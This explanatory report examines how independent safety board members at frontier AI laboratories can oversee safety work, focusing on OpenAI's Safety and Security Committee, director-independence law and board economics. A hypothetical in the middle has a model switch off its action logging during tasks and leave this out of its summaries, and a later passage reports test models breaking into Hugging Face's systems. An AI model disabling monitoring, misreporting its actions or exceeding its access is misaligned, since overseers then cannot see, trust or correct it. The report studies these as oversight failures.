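# Board oversight of AI safety work at frontier laboratories: how a safety board member's independence is established and tested

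## What it means for a board member to oversee AI safety work

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. These companies employ researchers to find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon, break into computer systems, or disobey the people running it. They also earn money by releasing the models, so their executives have a reason to hope for reassuring results. Some laboratories have therefore assigned certain directors to oversee safety and security. A safety board member is a director with this task, either at the company or at a nonprofit that controls it. Their oversight is worth little unless they are independent of the executives.

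The most fully documented case is OpenAI. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees safety and security across OpenAI. Christiano had led OpenAI's research on aligning models with human intentions from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated models for the US government. When he joined the board, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

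Evidence on whether a board member can oversee AI safety work comes from company law, economic theory, the laboratories' governing documents, statistical studies, surveys, reports of particular disputes, and outside assessments of the companies' safety work.

### Boards, directors and executives

A board of directors has final authority over a company. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions. Executives run the company day to day and work there full time, while most directors have other jobs and meet a few times a year. A person can be both an executive and a director, as many chief executives are.

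A full board cannot study every subject, so it delegates some to committees of a few directors. Most listed companies have one committee for audit, one for pay and one for nominating new directors, and either the audit committee or a separate risk committee oversees risk, according to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). That paper calls the board the only body that oversees the decisions of senior managers, who might otherwise pursue short-term performance and ignore risks. A safety committee uses the same arrangement to oversee dangerous models, but it works badly if the person under scrutiny is a member. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sat on the company's safety committee until September 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that when he left, the committee gained the power to delay launches, whereas previously it had only made recommendations.

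A director oversees safety research rather than running it because a director who chose the experiments and managed the researchers would end up judging their own work. A part-time director could hardly run the research well anyway. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) observes that a board has more influence over management than other actors do. That influence matters most when executives repeatedly put profits ahead of safety.

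Directors who stand back from the work depend on other people for their facts. Large companies usually address this with internal audit, a team of employees who check how the company handles risk and report to the board's audit committee, so that the managers they check do not control what they report. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* warns that internal auditors may lack expertise in technical risks, and *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* cites research from other industries in which people saw internal auditors as arriving too late or siding with management. The latter paper does not treat these faults as inherent in internal audit, but it advises AI companies to guard against them.

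### What there is to oversee

Safety researchers need computing power as well as salaries, because testing a large model means running it many times on chips that colleagues want for training the next one. Safeguards use computing power too. OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A manager with a deadline may want to reduce that overhead, so a director can ask at every meeting whether the monitoring still covers everything it covered at the last one.

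Staffing is harder to judge from a boardroom. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Both statements could be true if the team kept its name but many of its members moved. A director would learn more by asking who now runs each test and who can delay a launch over the result than by asking whether the team exists.

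Researchers also need some freedom to choose questions whose answers may be unwelcome, to report upwards, and to publish so that outsiders can check the work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish, and described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on risk. This is one former employee's account, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

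Oversight also covers the evidence behind a decision to train or release a model. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that its model Astra had reached the level of hacking ability it classes as Critical. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* bases that judgement on further evaluations, which followed an earlier, less certain assessment. A director need not repeat the evaluations, but should know who ran them, whether they could have led to the opposite conclusion, and how well the safeguards performed in their own tests.

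When a committee first sees such evidence also matters. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the company's safeguards into those for research, internal use and release to customers. A committee that reviews a model only before release gets involved at the third stage, when staff may have been working with the model for weeks.

### From researcher to director

Directors seldom see raw results. In a large laboratory, a researcher tells a manager, the manager tells an internal review group, the group advises an executive, and the executive briefs the board committee. At OpenAI, the review group is the Safety Advisory Group, a staff group rather than a board body. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a company spokesperson said in 2025 that the group's leadership rotates in one-year terms.

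In a hypothetical case, a researcher runs a new model through 400 long office tasks six weeks before launch. In 12 of them, the model switches off the software that records its actions, and in 9 of those 12, its closing summary leaves this out.

The researcher could decide not to report the finding. Twelve cases are few, the test itself may be faulty, and people still bring up a colleague's false alarm from the spring. She spends a week checking and then writes it up with the numbers. Her manager reasonably asks for 4,000 runs, but the computing time for them only becomes available two weeks later. Meanwhile, he enters the result in a weekly list as "occasional logging failures in long tasks". The description is accurate, but a reader would no longer guess from it that the model had switched the logging off. If he had moved her to another project that week, nobody would have run the larger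 test.

The larger test gives 118 cases in 4,000, again about 3%. The company's written danger thresholds concern weapons and hacking, so the review group finds none that fits and records that the model crosses no threshold. It could as easily have deferred the item to its next meeting. With ten days left, the responsible executive approves a fix that blocks the particular command the model had used, and no one has time to test whether the model finds another. She gives the matter one line in her briefing to the committee: "Logging issue found in testing; fixed." The line is on page 41 of a document that the directors receive two days before they meet. If none of them asks what caused the issue, the launch goes ahead.

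A committee would struggle to detect the loss in this story because nobody lied, each person could defend what they did, and the one line the committee received was true. A director who wants to catch such cases needs a second way to learn the facts, such as talking privately with researchers or comparing a few randomly chosen original reports with executives' summaries of them. Staff can also make contact themselves. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group directly, though by then OpenAI had dismissed all three.

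### The five parts of independence

A board member is independent if the laboratory's leadership does not influence their finances, appointment and removal, access to information, authority, or freedom to speak. Company law tests independence mainly by financial and personal ties, so a director could pass even if executives withheld whatever information they chose.

A director's financial independence depends on who pays the director and what the director would lose if the company did badly. Fees are the most visible tie, but shares, a grant to the director's own institute or the hope of a later job may matter more. Sitting on a nonprofit's board does not remove the problem. The OpenAI Foundation holds a significant stake in the company it controls, so the money it has for charitable work grows with the company's value even if no director owns shares.

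A director's independence depends partly on who appoints them and who can remove them. A director whose term the chief executive can end has a reason to be cautious. This is a practical risk at OpenAI, where three directors who focused on safety lost their seats after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and quickly rehired him, according to Fortune.

Information may be the part of oversight that executives can most easily restrict unnoticed, so the test is who decides what the director sees. A director who can call any researcher and hire technical help is far better placed than one who reads what executives send. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, was "cautiously optimistic" about the SSC, particularly if it could actually hire staff. Two months after joining, Christiano told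 Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that "our risk assessment and governance" were probably not mature enough to notice when things were starting to go wrong.

A safety board member's authority consists of what they can decide without an executive's consent. O'Brien describes the SSC as able to halt a release, but its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told him that the committee could "request delays" until the company had met certain conditions. Halting a release and requesting a delay are different powers. Outsiders cannot tell from the committee's record which one it holds in practice, because Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release. Published policies do not settle such questions either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 90% for having a board committee that oversees risk decisions. The evidence it quotes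 is the company's own sentence leaving final decisions to the board or its risk committee, which does not show whether the board has ever overruled anyone.

The last test is whether the person can speak publicly, and about what. Kolter declined to answer O'Brien, saying that the committee's proceedings are confidential. In September 2026 Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over the next year at 4%. In November he told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and that laboratories should stop improving their algorithms until they could protect them from theft. He said he was speaking as a private citizen, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that he did not say where anyone at the companies stood on a pause. His board seat has clearly not stopped him from giving his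 views on the industry, but neither he nor Kolter has said publicly whether the committee has ever objected to a release, or what happened if it did.

### Interference and ordinary management

Interference is action by leadership that changes what safety staff study, conclude, report or publish, for reasons other than the merits of the work. The same act can be interference or ordinary management, depending on the reason for it. Suppose an executive moves six researchers from a study of deceptive behaviour in models to a study of hacking. If she thinks hacking is the more urgent danger, she is setting priorities, which is her job even if she is mistaken, but if she moves them because the first study threatens a launch date, she is interfering. It helps to ask whether she would still have moved them if the early results had been reassuring.

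Trade secrets are a harder case. Laboratories hide the internal designs of their models from competitors, and a rule requiring this would meet a strict reading of the definition because it changes what staff publish. A sensible rule would restrict technical details but not conclusions, since a researcher can report that a new design makes a model harder to supervise without describing the design. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to its systems much like an employee's, but told its own employees not to share model designs with them because of the risk of leaks, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. After a similar trial at OpenAI, METR said that the company had redacted some of the findings it could share. Readers of the redacted version cannot know whether the missing passages contained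 model designs or embarrassing findings. A safety board member could find out by reading the original, and protecting secrets from competitors is not a good reason for executives to refuse.

Retaliation, which means punishing an employee for raising a concern, interferes less directly, by teaching colleagues that they could be punished for reporting too. It also makes official explanations of little use to an overseer. OpenAI says that it dismissed Korbak and his two colleagues for a breach of trust, while Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety first, as Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* points out that a company that had fired people for raising concerns would have strong incentives not to admit it. An innocent company would issue much the same denial as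 a guilty one, so a director who wants to know whether the company retaliated has to check records made before anyone needed an explanation.

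## What company law and economic theory say about independent directors

Stock exchanges test a director's independence with fixed limits on financial and employment ties to the company. Judges in Delaware, where OpenAI, Anthropic and most other large American companies are incorporated, look at the director's whole relationship with the people whose conduct is in question. These tests grew out of disputes over pay, the sale of companies and shareholder lawsuits, so they fit a safety role imperfectly.

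### The stock-exchange rules

Section 303A.02 of the New York Stock Exchange rulebook sets out when a listed company's director counts as independent. The board must find that the director has no material relationship with the company, either personally or through another organisation. Fixed rules also disqualify some people whatever the board finds, and the main ones cover the previous three years. A director is not independent if, in that time, he or she worked for the company or a close relative was one of its executive officers. The same applies if the director or a close relative received more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve months of that period, not counting fees for board work. The exchange raised this limit from $100,000 in 2008 to match the sum at which federal rules require companies to disclose certain dealings with insiders (Mondaq, 2008).

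These limits exclude some people who would suit a safety role. A researcher who resigned a year ago in protest at a laboratory's safety record would fail the employment test, even though a retired banker who has never read a model evaluation would pass it. Christiano left OpenAI's staff in 2021, so his old job would not disqualify him under the test.

Under the exchange's rules, even a large shareholding does not by itself prevent a director from counting as independent, because the exchange is also concerned here with independence from management. This makes sense for setting the chief executive's pay, since a large shareholder wants to pay no more than necessary, but less sense for deciding whether to delay a product, because the shareholder may dislike the delay as much as the chief executive does.

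Gifts to charities are also exempt from the fixed limit on business payments. A company could give $5 million a year to a research institute that one of its directors runs, and the director could still count as independent. The company would have to disclose the gift, and the board would have to consider whether it created a material relationship. This matters in AI safety because many of the experts a board might recruit work at universities and nonprofits that seek outside funding.

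A listed company does not need a majority of independent directors if one person, group or company holds more than half the votes for its board. A founder-controlled laboratory could therefore list its shares with a board made up mostly of insiders, although its audit committee would still have to be independent. An unlisted laboratory can call any director independent without applying the exchange's test.

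### Delaware's inquiry into personal and business ties

Delaware judges often examine independence when a shareholder sues directors on the company's behalf. The decision to sue normally belongs to the board, so the shareholder must first show that at least half of the directors could not make it impartially. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), a case about contaminated ice cream, the outcome of this test depended on whether one director of Blue Bell Creameries, W.J. Rankin, was independent. He had retired from the company and had once voted against letting its chief executive, Paul Kruse, also chair the board. The lower court considered him independent.

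The Delaware Supreme Court found enough reason to doubt Rankin's independence. He owed his long career to the Kruse family, which had also supported a fundraising campaign that put his name on a college building. The court thought voting against Kruse on one question was much easier than deciding to sue him. Willkie's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand* (2019) quotes the court as saying that "friendships are meaningful to human beings" and that judges must give weight to their effect on impartiality. One vote against the chief executive is therefore weak evidence that a safety committee member would support a more serious step.

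Courts still examine directors' connections closely. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had a committee of two directors investigate a lawsuit against some of their colleagues, and the committee recommended ending the suit. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Denies Special Litigation Committee's Motion To Terminate* reports that the Delaware Court of Chancery refused in January 2026 because one member's connections to a defendant raised a material question about his independence.

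The Delaware legislature narrowed the inquiry in March 2025 with SB 21. When a director or controlling shareholder has a personal interest in a deal, the act can protect the deal from legal challenge if an informed committee of disinterested directors approves it. For listed companies, the act also presumes that a director is disinterested if the director is not a party to the deal and the board has found that he or she meets the exchange's independence rules. A challenger needs substantial and specific facts to rebut that presumption, and nomination by an interested person is not enough on its own. In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the act in Rutledge v. Clearway Energy. According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, the court rejected arguments that the act unlawfully took powers from the Court of Chancery, the state's business court,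 and that it unlawfully cancelled claims shareholders already had.

Releasing a model is not a deal of this kind, so SB 21 would seldom settle a dispute about safety. The law could matter if a listed laboratory wanted to rent computing power from a company that its chief executive partly owned. A judge assessing the independence of the directors who approved the contract would start from the exchange's rules, which emphasize money and employment.

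None of this law deals well with dependence on management for technical information. A director who owns no shares in the laboratory, has never worked there and has no friends there passes every test above, even if they cannot understand an evaluation report without the chief scientist's help. If the chief scientist leaves out an experiment, that director will not know to ask for it. The people most likely to notice the omission have often worked at a laboratory, owned its shares or made friends there, so a board that applies the formal tests strictly may exclude the expertise it needs.

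### The duty to oversee

Directors can be liable for failing to oversee a company even if they have no conflict of interest. The rule comes from In re Caremark (1996), which concerned a healthcare company that prosecutors accused of paying doctors to refer patients. The company paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements, and shareholders sued its directors. In approving a settlement, the Court of Chancery said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company obeys the law. It also said that a claim that directors failed in this duty is possibly the hardest kind to win in company law.

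Stone v. Ritter (2006) confirmed the modern test for holding directors liable for failed oversight. A shareholder must show that the directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored it. The shareholder must prove bad faith, and carelessness is not enough.

Marchand v. Barnhill also revived these claims. In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream sickened many people and killed three, and the company recalled all its products (Skadden, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, 2019). Blue Bell had sanitation manuals and outside auditors, and its managers had received repeated positive tests for listeria. But the board had no food safety committee, no rule requiring managers to report on food safety and no regular time to discuss it, and its minutes recorded no discussion of the positive tests. The Delaware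 Supreme Court held that these allegations, if true, supported the inference that the directors had made no good-faith effort to oversee the company's most important risk. The directors argued that Blue Bell had followed food regulations, but this did not show that the board had any way of learning about contamination.

In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing. Two of its 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The board had no committee with direct responsibility for aircraft safety, and its audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. Managers sent the directors safety information when they saw fit, and the board had no regular way to receive employees' safety complaints. The court also thought it plausible that the directors had ignored a warning when they treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. It let the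 suit proceed, and the parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors again after a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. By then, according to Wachtell Lipton (2026), the board had created an aerospace safety committee. In August 2026 the judge who had written the 2021 ruling dismissed the whole case. The shareholders had objected that the board kept its production targets despite knowing that the company faced general safety risks, but the court held that this did not overcome the presumption of good faith (Debevoise, *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims*, 2026).

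An AI laboratory's directors would probably get the same protection. If they had a safety committee, heard regular reports and approved an aggressive launch schedule, a Caremark claim would likely fail even if the launch went badly. The threat of these suits gives directors good reason to make sure information reaches them, but it has much less influence on what they then decide.

Some claims survive a motion to dismiss. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* describes a September 2025 ruling that let most of a suit proceed against former directors and officers of Teligent, a drug maker, over their oversight of compliance with federal drug rules. Such a ruling does not establish that the directors did anything wrong, and cases rarely reach judgment. The first Caremark trial, over Blue Bell, ended only in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's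 *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would very probably win, although their testimony about how warnings reached them had raised doubts in court.

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026 (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, 2026). Oversight claims, known as Caremark claims, usually concern breaches of the law, so they are harder to bring when a laboratory takes serious risks without breaking any law. Safety legislation reduces that difficulty. Since January 2026, for example, California has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a board that ignored breaches of the framework would be more exposed to a claim.

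Another difficulty is that the harm may come from a customer. *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims* (Sultanian, 2026) describes a recent ruling that directors' oversight duties cover compliance inside the company but not the detection of misconduct by third parties. A board that ignored its own researchers' test results would therefore be easier to sue than one that failed to foresee how a customer would misuse the model.

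### Who can see the records

A director of a Delaware company who suspects a briefing is incomplete can demand to see its books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the director's role. If the company refuses, the director can ask the Court of Chancery to order access, and the company must prove the purpose is improper. The right generally extends to the company's legal advice. In Kalisman v. Friedman (2013), the court recognised exceptions where the director has agreed to a limit, where the board has openly formed a separate committee to take the advice, or where the director and the company have clearly become opponents.

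A safety board member at the company could therefore ask for the original evaluation logs as well as the summary. But the statutory right covers only existing records, so it does not oblige anyone to run a missing test, and the director must know which file to ask for. For a director of a nonprofit parent, the right covers the parent's own records. Seeing the subsidiary's records may require an agreement between the parent and the subsidiary, or the parent's help.

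An observer has a weaker position than a director. An observer can attend board meetings and receive papers only on terms agreed with the company, which often let it withhold documents or ask the observer to leave when directors discuss legal advice. The observer has no vote and no statutory right to go to court for records. In Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals (2019), a federal appeals court declined to treat two observers as directors under securities law, partly because they could not vote. An observer may still hear about a launch early enough to object, but has no formal way to stop it.

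SB 21 narrowed shareholders' rights to inspect company records, which were already weaker than directors' rights. Shareholders can now usually obtain only formal records, such as minutes and papers that went to the board. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds the Validity of Senate Bill 21* (2026) presents this as a limit on vexatious demands. In the earlier hypothetical case of the model that switched off its logging, a shareholder might obtain the briefing that described the problem as fixed, but probably not the researcher's figures from 4,000 test runs.

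### Who can enforce the directors' duties

An ordinary company's shareholders can sue its directors on its behalf. A charity has no shareholders, and members of the public usually cannot sue its directors for neglecting its mission. Enforcement falls mainly to the state attorney general, whose office has many other duties and may learn of a problem only after the damage is done. Some states let a charity's directors sue one another, but this helps only if one of them is willing to.

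A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. In Delaware, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce that balance. For a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At an unlisted laboratory worth $500 billion, the shareholders suing would need to own $10 billion of shares between them. The statute gives people whom an unsafe model might injure no claim based on the company's public purpose.

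Even a shareholder with enough shares to sue would probably lose. The law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. This protects directors who rush a launch as well as those who delay one at the shareholders' expense, though a delay could be harder to justify at an ordinary company. A nonprofit parent with a large shareholding may be the most likely enforcer of a safety purpose, but its own directors would decide whether to sue, so their independence would matter too.

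### Why successful chief executives get friendlier boards

The law tests directors' independence after they are chosen. In *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998), the economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach modelled how directors are chosen.

At the start, nobody knows how able the chief executive is. The directors revise their estimate when they see the company's results, and they dismiss the chief executive if they now expect a replacement to do better. Otherwise, the chief executive has bargaining power and negotiates with them over pay and over who will fill vacant board seats. The new board then decides how much effort to spend on learning more about the chief executive, and can still dismiss the chief executive if it learns something bad.

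In the model, the chief executive wants directors who will put less effort into scrutiny, because closer scrutiny could lead to dismissal. Existing directors partly agree to this to keep a chief executive they value. They also risk less by agreeing, since a chief executive with a strong record is less likely to turn out worse than a replacement. The board therefore becomes less independent over a successful tenure and more independent after poor results, even if nobody deceives anyone.

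For ordinary business risks, the bargain may be sensible, because good results are evidence that the chief executive needs less watching. At a frontier laboratory, revenue and popular products are little evidence of whether the next AI system is safe. Commercial success could still give the chief executive enough bargaining power to weaken the board, including its scrutiny of safety. OpenAI's board changed in this direction when Altman returned in 2023, but the economic model fits that episode only loosely because it leaves out employees, whose threats to leave with Altman gave him much of his bargaining power.

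A laboratory can keep its safety directors out of this bargain by having an outside body appoint them for fixed terms. The chief executive then cannot use good results to bargain for more agreeable directors. This works only if the outside body is free of the chief executive's influence.

### Why a strict board may hear less

In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira model a board that both advises and monitors management. The chief executive knows things about the company that the board does not, and sometimes prefers a different project from the one that would be best for shareholders. If the chief executive shares this information, directors can give better advice, but they can also monitor more effectively and may overrule the chief executive's choice. Sharing is riskier with a more independent board because it monitors harder. Past a certain level of independence,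 the chief executive prefers to withhold the information and forgo the advice.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, management finds a problem before each launch and can disclose it to the board or keep it back. The board's advice on the problem is worth 6 points to management, but if the board overrules management, the launch is late and management loses 20 points. Management therefore discloses the problem as long as the chance of being overruled is below 30%, because the expected loss is then less than 6 points.

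| Board | Chance of overruling management after disclosure | Expected cost of disclosure | Management's choice | Launches delayed per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10% | 2 | Disclose | 10 |
| Firm | 25% | 5 | Disclose | 25 |
| Strict | 50% | 10 | Keep quiet | 0 |

The strict board would delay the most launches if it knew about the problems, but it delays none because it never hears of them. Adams and Ferreira therefore conclude that shareholders can sometimes do better with a friendlier board. The conclusion is weaker for safety. If 50 of the 100 problems justified a delay, even the firm board would allow at least 25 launches that should have waited, and the harm could fall on people who own no shares.

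The model also assumes that management values the board's advice, but laboratory executives with hundreds of researchers may learn little from part-time directors. If the advice in the illustration were worth only 1 point, management would not disclose information even to the lenient board. An expert director could offer more valuable advice. If that advice were worth 12 points, management would disclose information to the strict board, provided that the director's expertise did not also make the board more likely to overrule management.

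The model also treats management as one person who knows everything. In a laboratory, as in the logging case, a chief executive who wants to be open may not know of anything alarming to disclose. But directors can also ask the researchers, who know more than the executives, so management cannot count on the board remaining ignorant.

Suppose the strict board has an even chance of learning about a problem from someone else. Management gets useful advice only if it comes forward first, and the board is equally likely to overrule management however it learns of the problem. Keeping quiet reduces management's expected loss from 10 points to 5 but forgoes advice worth 6, so management does better to disclose. In this example, disclosure is the better choice if other sources would reveal more than 40% of the problems.

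A penalty for concealment has a similar effect. If the other sources catch only 20% of problems, keeping quiet saves management 8 points, 2 more than the advice is worth. A penalty of more than 10 points for each discovered concealment would cancel that advantage. Officers who conceal problems could face a lawsuit under Delaware law, since the Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that officers have their own oversight duties, including a duty to report serious warnings upwards. A claimant would still have to prove bad faith, so dismissal or lost pay would probably be a more credible penalty.

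The model is therefore a reason to give directors information that does not pass through management. Besides hiring technical help and talking privately with researchers, a safety committee could have an outside evaluator report to it directly. It could also require certain test results to be sent to it automatically, so that no executive decides whether to send them. Adams and Ferreira also consider two-tier boards, which can separate advice from supervision. A laboratory could similarly let executives consult one group of experts and have another decide whether to allow a launch, although the second group would still need its own source of information.

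Under the NYSE manual, listed companies' audit committees must let employees raise accounting concerns confidentially and anonymously, and their pay committees can hire advisers at the company's expense. The manual has no equivalent rules for safety committees, so a laboratory that wants these arrangements has to write them into its own governing documents. For a reporting channel to work, researchers must also expect to keep their jobs after using it, which depends partly on laws against retaliation.

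## What OpenAI's governing documents give its safety committee

Company law does not specify how a laboratory should set up a safety committee, so OpenAI's board made its own rules in 2024. The attorneys general of California and Delaware added to them in October 2025, when the company needed their consent to reorganise. The committee now has formal authority to stop the release of a model, which it did not have when it began. But two of the documents that define its powers are still private, and the public ones set hardly any conditions for who may sit on it.

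### The first committee

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, a leading safety researcher, had left that month, and Leike had accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Fortune, 2024). Four directors led the committee: Bret Taylor, who chaired both the committee and the board; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony lawyer; and Altman. Five senior employees, including the head of the preparedness team and the chief scientist, also had seats (OpenAI, 2024).

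Six of the committee's nine members worked for OpenAI, and one of them, Altman, was the other five's boss. The employees knew the models far better than the outside directors did, so the committee could have given the board good advice. But it was a poor check on Altman, because an employee who thought he was launching a model too early would have had to argue that in front of him. The committee's first task was to review OpenAI's safeguards within 90 days and recommend changes to the full board.

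### The changes of September 2024

After that review, the board rebuilt the committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) called it an "independent Board oversight committee" and named Zico Kolter, who headed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. The update did not list Altman, Taylor or the five employees as members and did not explain why.

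Company leaders would now brief the committee on the safety tests for each major release, and it would have regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams. It would also approve a new framework for deciding whether a model was ready to launch. OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches, and use its new power to delay them, "along with the full board". That wording does not settle whose decision would stand if the committee wanted to delay a launch and the other directors did not. OpenAI also did not say who would choose the teams' representatives. If managers choose them, a researcher with unwelcome results might never meet the committee.

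The announcement is only a summary. The committee's legal authority comes from a resolution that the directors signed the day before, on 15 September 2024. OpenAI has not published the resolution, and outsiders know only the one phrase that the later agreement with California quotes. They do not know whether the resolution sets a voting rule, fixes the members' terms or limits the grounds for removing them.

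### The power to stop a release

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could intervene because the nonprofit is a charity. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are all of humanity. Under pressure from both states, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC.

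OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) on 27 October 2025. Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments Attorney General Kathy Jennings obtained in return. In the recapitalization, OpenAI replaced the ownership interests in its business with new shares.

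Under both agreements, the SSC can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even if the company's own danger thresholds would allow the release. In the earlier hypothetical, the model that switched off its logging crossed no threshold, but the committee could still have stopped the launch if it had known what the researcher knew.

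The California memorandum also provides for a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. A right to approve a launch is stronger than a right to halt one, because the launch waits if the committee hears nothing or cannot agree, instead of going ahead. But an approval right would not have helped in the logging case if the directors had approved the launch after reading the one line in their briefing.

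Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, says OpenAI has not disclosed the contract's terms or confirmed that it is in force. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had "formally requested" two delays.

It is also unclear how early in a model's development the committee can step in. Its power to halt a release does not obviously cover training or internal testing, when serious harm can already occur. In July 2026, for example, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. The committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and its approval right seems to have the same scope. But it is not clear from the public text whether OpenAI must ask the committee before starting a large training run.

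### What directors may weigh

On safety and security questions, OpenAI's charter requires the company's directors to consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests, which a PBC's directors would usually balance against its public purpose. The rule also applies to SSC members' decisions.

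If a month's delay would cost $3 billion in sales, an OpenAI director deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough would have to ignore that loss. A director of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh it against the danger.

The charter also requires that director to ignore the Foundation's own interest as a shareholder, but the Foundation still has a large financial incentive. In 2025 it received a stake of about 26% in the company, worth $130 billion at the time, and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Those figures value the whole company at about $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would take it to about $5 trillion even if it issued no new shares. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warned that the warrant could make the Foundation favour speed and bias the SSC's decisions on releases.

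Neither attorney general's published terms define a safety and security issue. A launch date can look like a business matter when the sales team promises it to a customer, then become a safety matter months later when a test goes wrong. By then, a delay would break a contract. If the directors ignored the mission-only rule when the date was promised because nobody had raised a safety question, they will find it harder to apply after the test.

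The mission is also broad enough that executives can restate commercial arguments in its terms. An executive who cannot oppose a delay because it would cost money can still argue that it would harm humanity by letting a less careful competitor take the lead. He might be right. A director could test the argument by asking whether he also makes it when a delay would cost the company nothing.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

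The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Not For Private Gain explained that other shareholders can remove directors only by a two-thirds vote, and can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

This gives the Foundation a great deal of formal control. In early September 2026, however, nine of its ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the company's board. In practice, the Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors was held mostly by those directors themselves.

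The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. Employees and managers do not count as independent, and the company's board judges whether any other relationship could compromise a director's judgement. Altman was the only director who worked for OpenAI, so the rule on employees and managers excluded only him. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten Foundation directors, including Altman, as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run financial companies that buy OpenAI's products.

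The list comes from critics, and a tie does not show that anyone has acted on it. D'Angelo's tie matters most for safety, because he served on the SSC in 2024 and his company is a major OpenAI customer. A customer may want new models quickly, but it also suffers if they are unreliable.

OpenAI plans to list its shares, possibly in 2027. Because the Foundation appoints all the company's directors, OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company under stock-exchange rules. It would then not need a majority of independent directors under those rules, but the memorandum would still require one.

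The independence rule covers the company's board and its committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations, but not the SSC. For the SSC, the memorandum requires only that the chair not sit on the company's board. Unless the unpublished resolution of 2024 forbids it, the Foundation's board could put Altman back on the committee.

The states' main remedy for the overlap is training. Directors who sit on both boards must take a yearly course on the duties they owe to each. Outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer teach it, so a company employee helps explain when directors must set the company's interests aside.

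### Access to information

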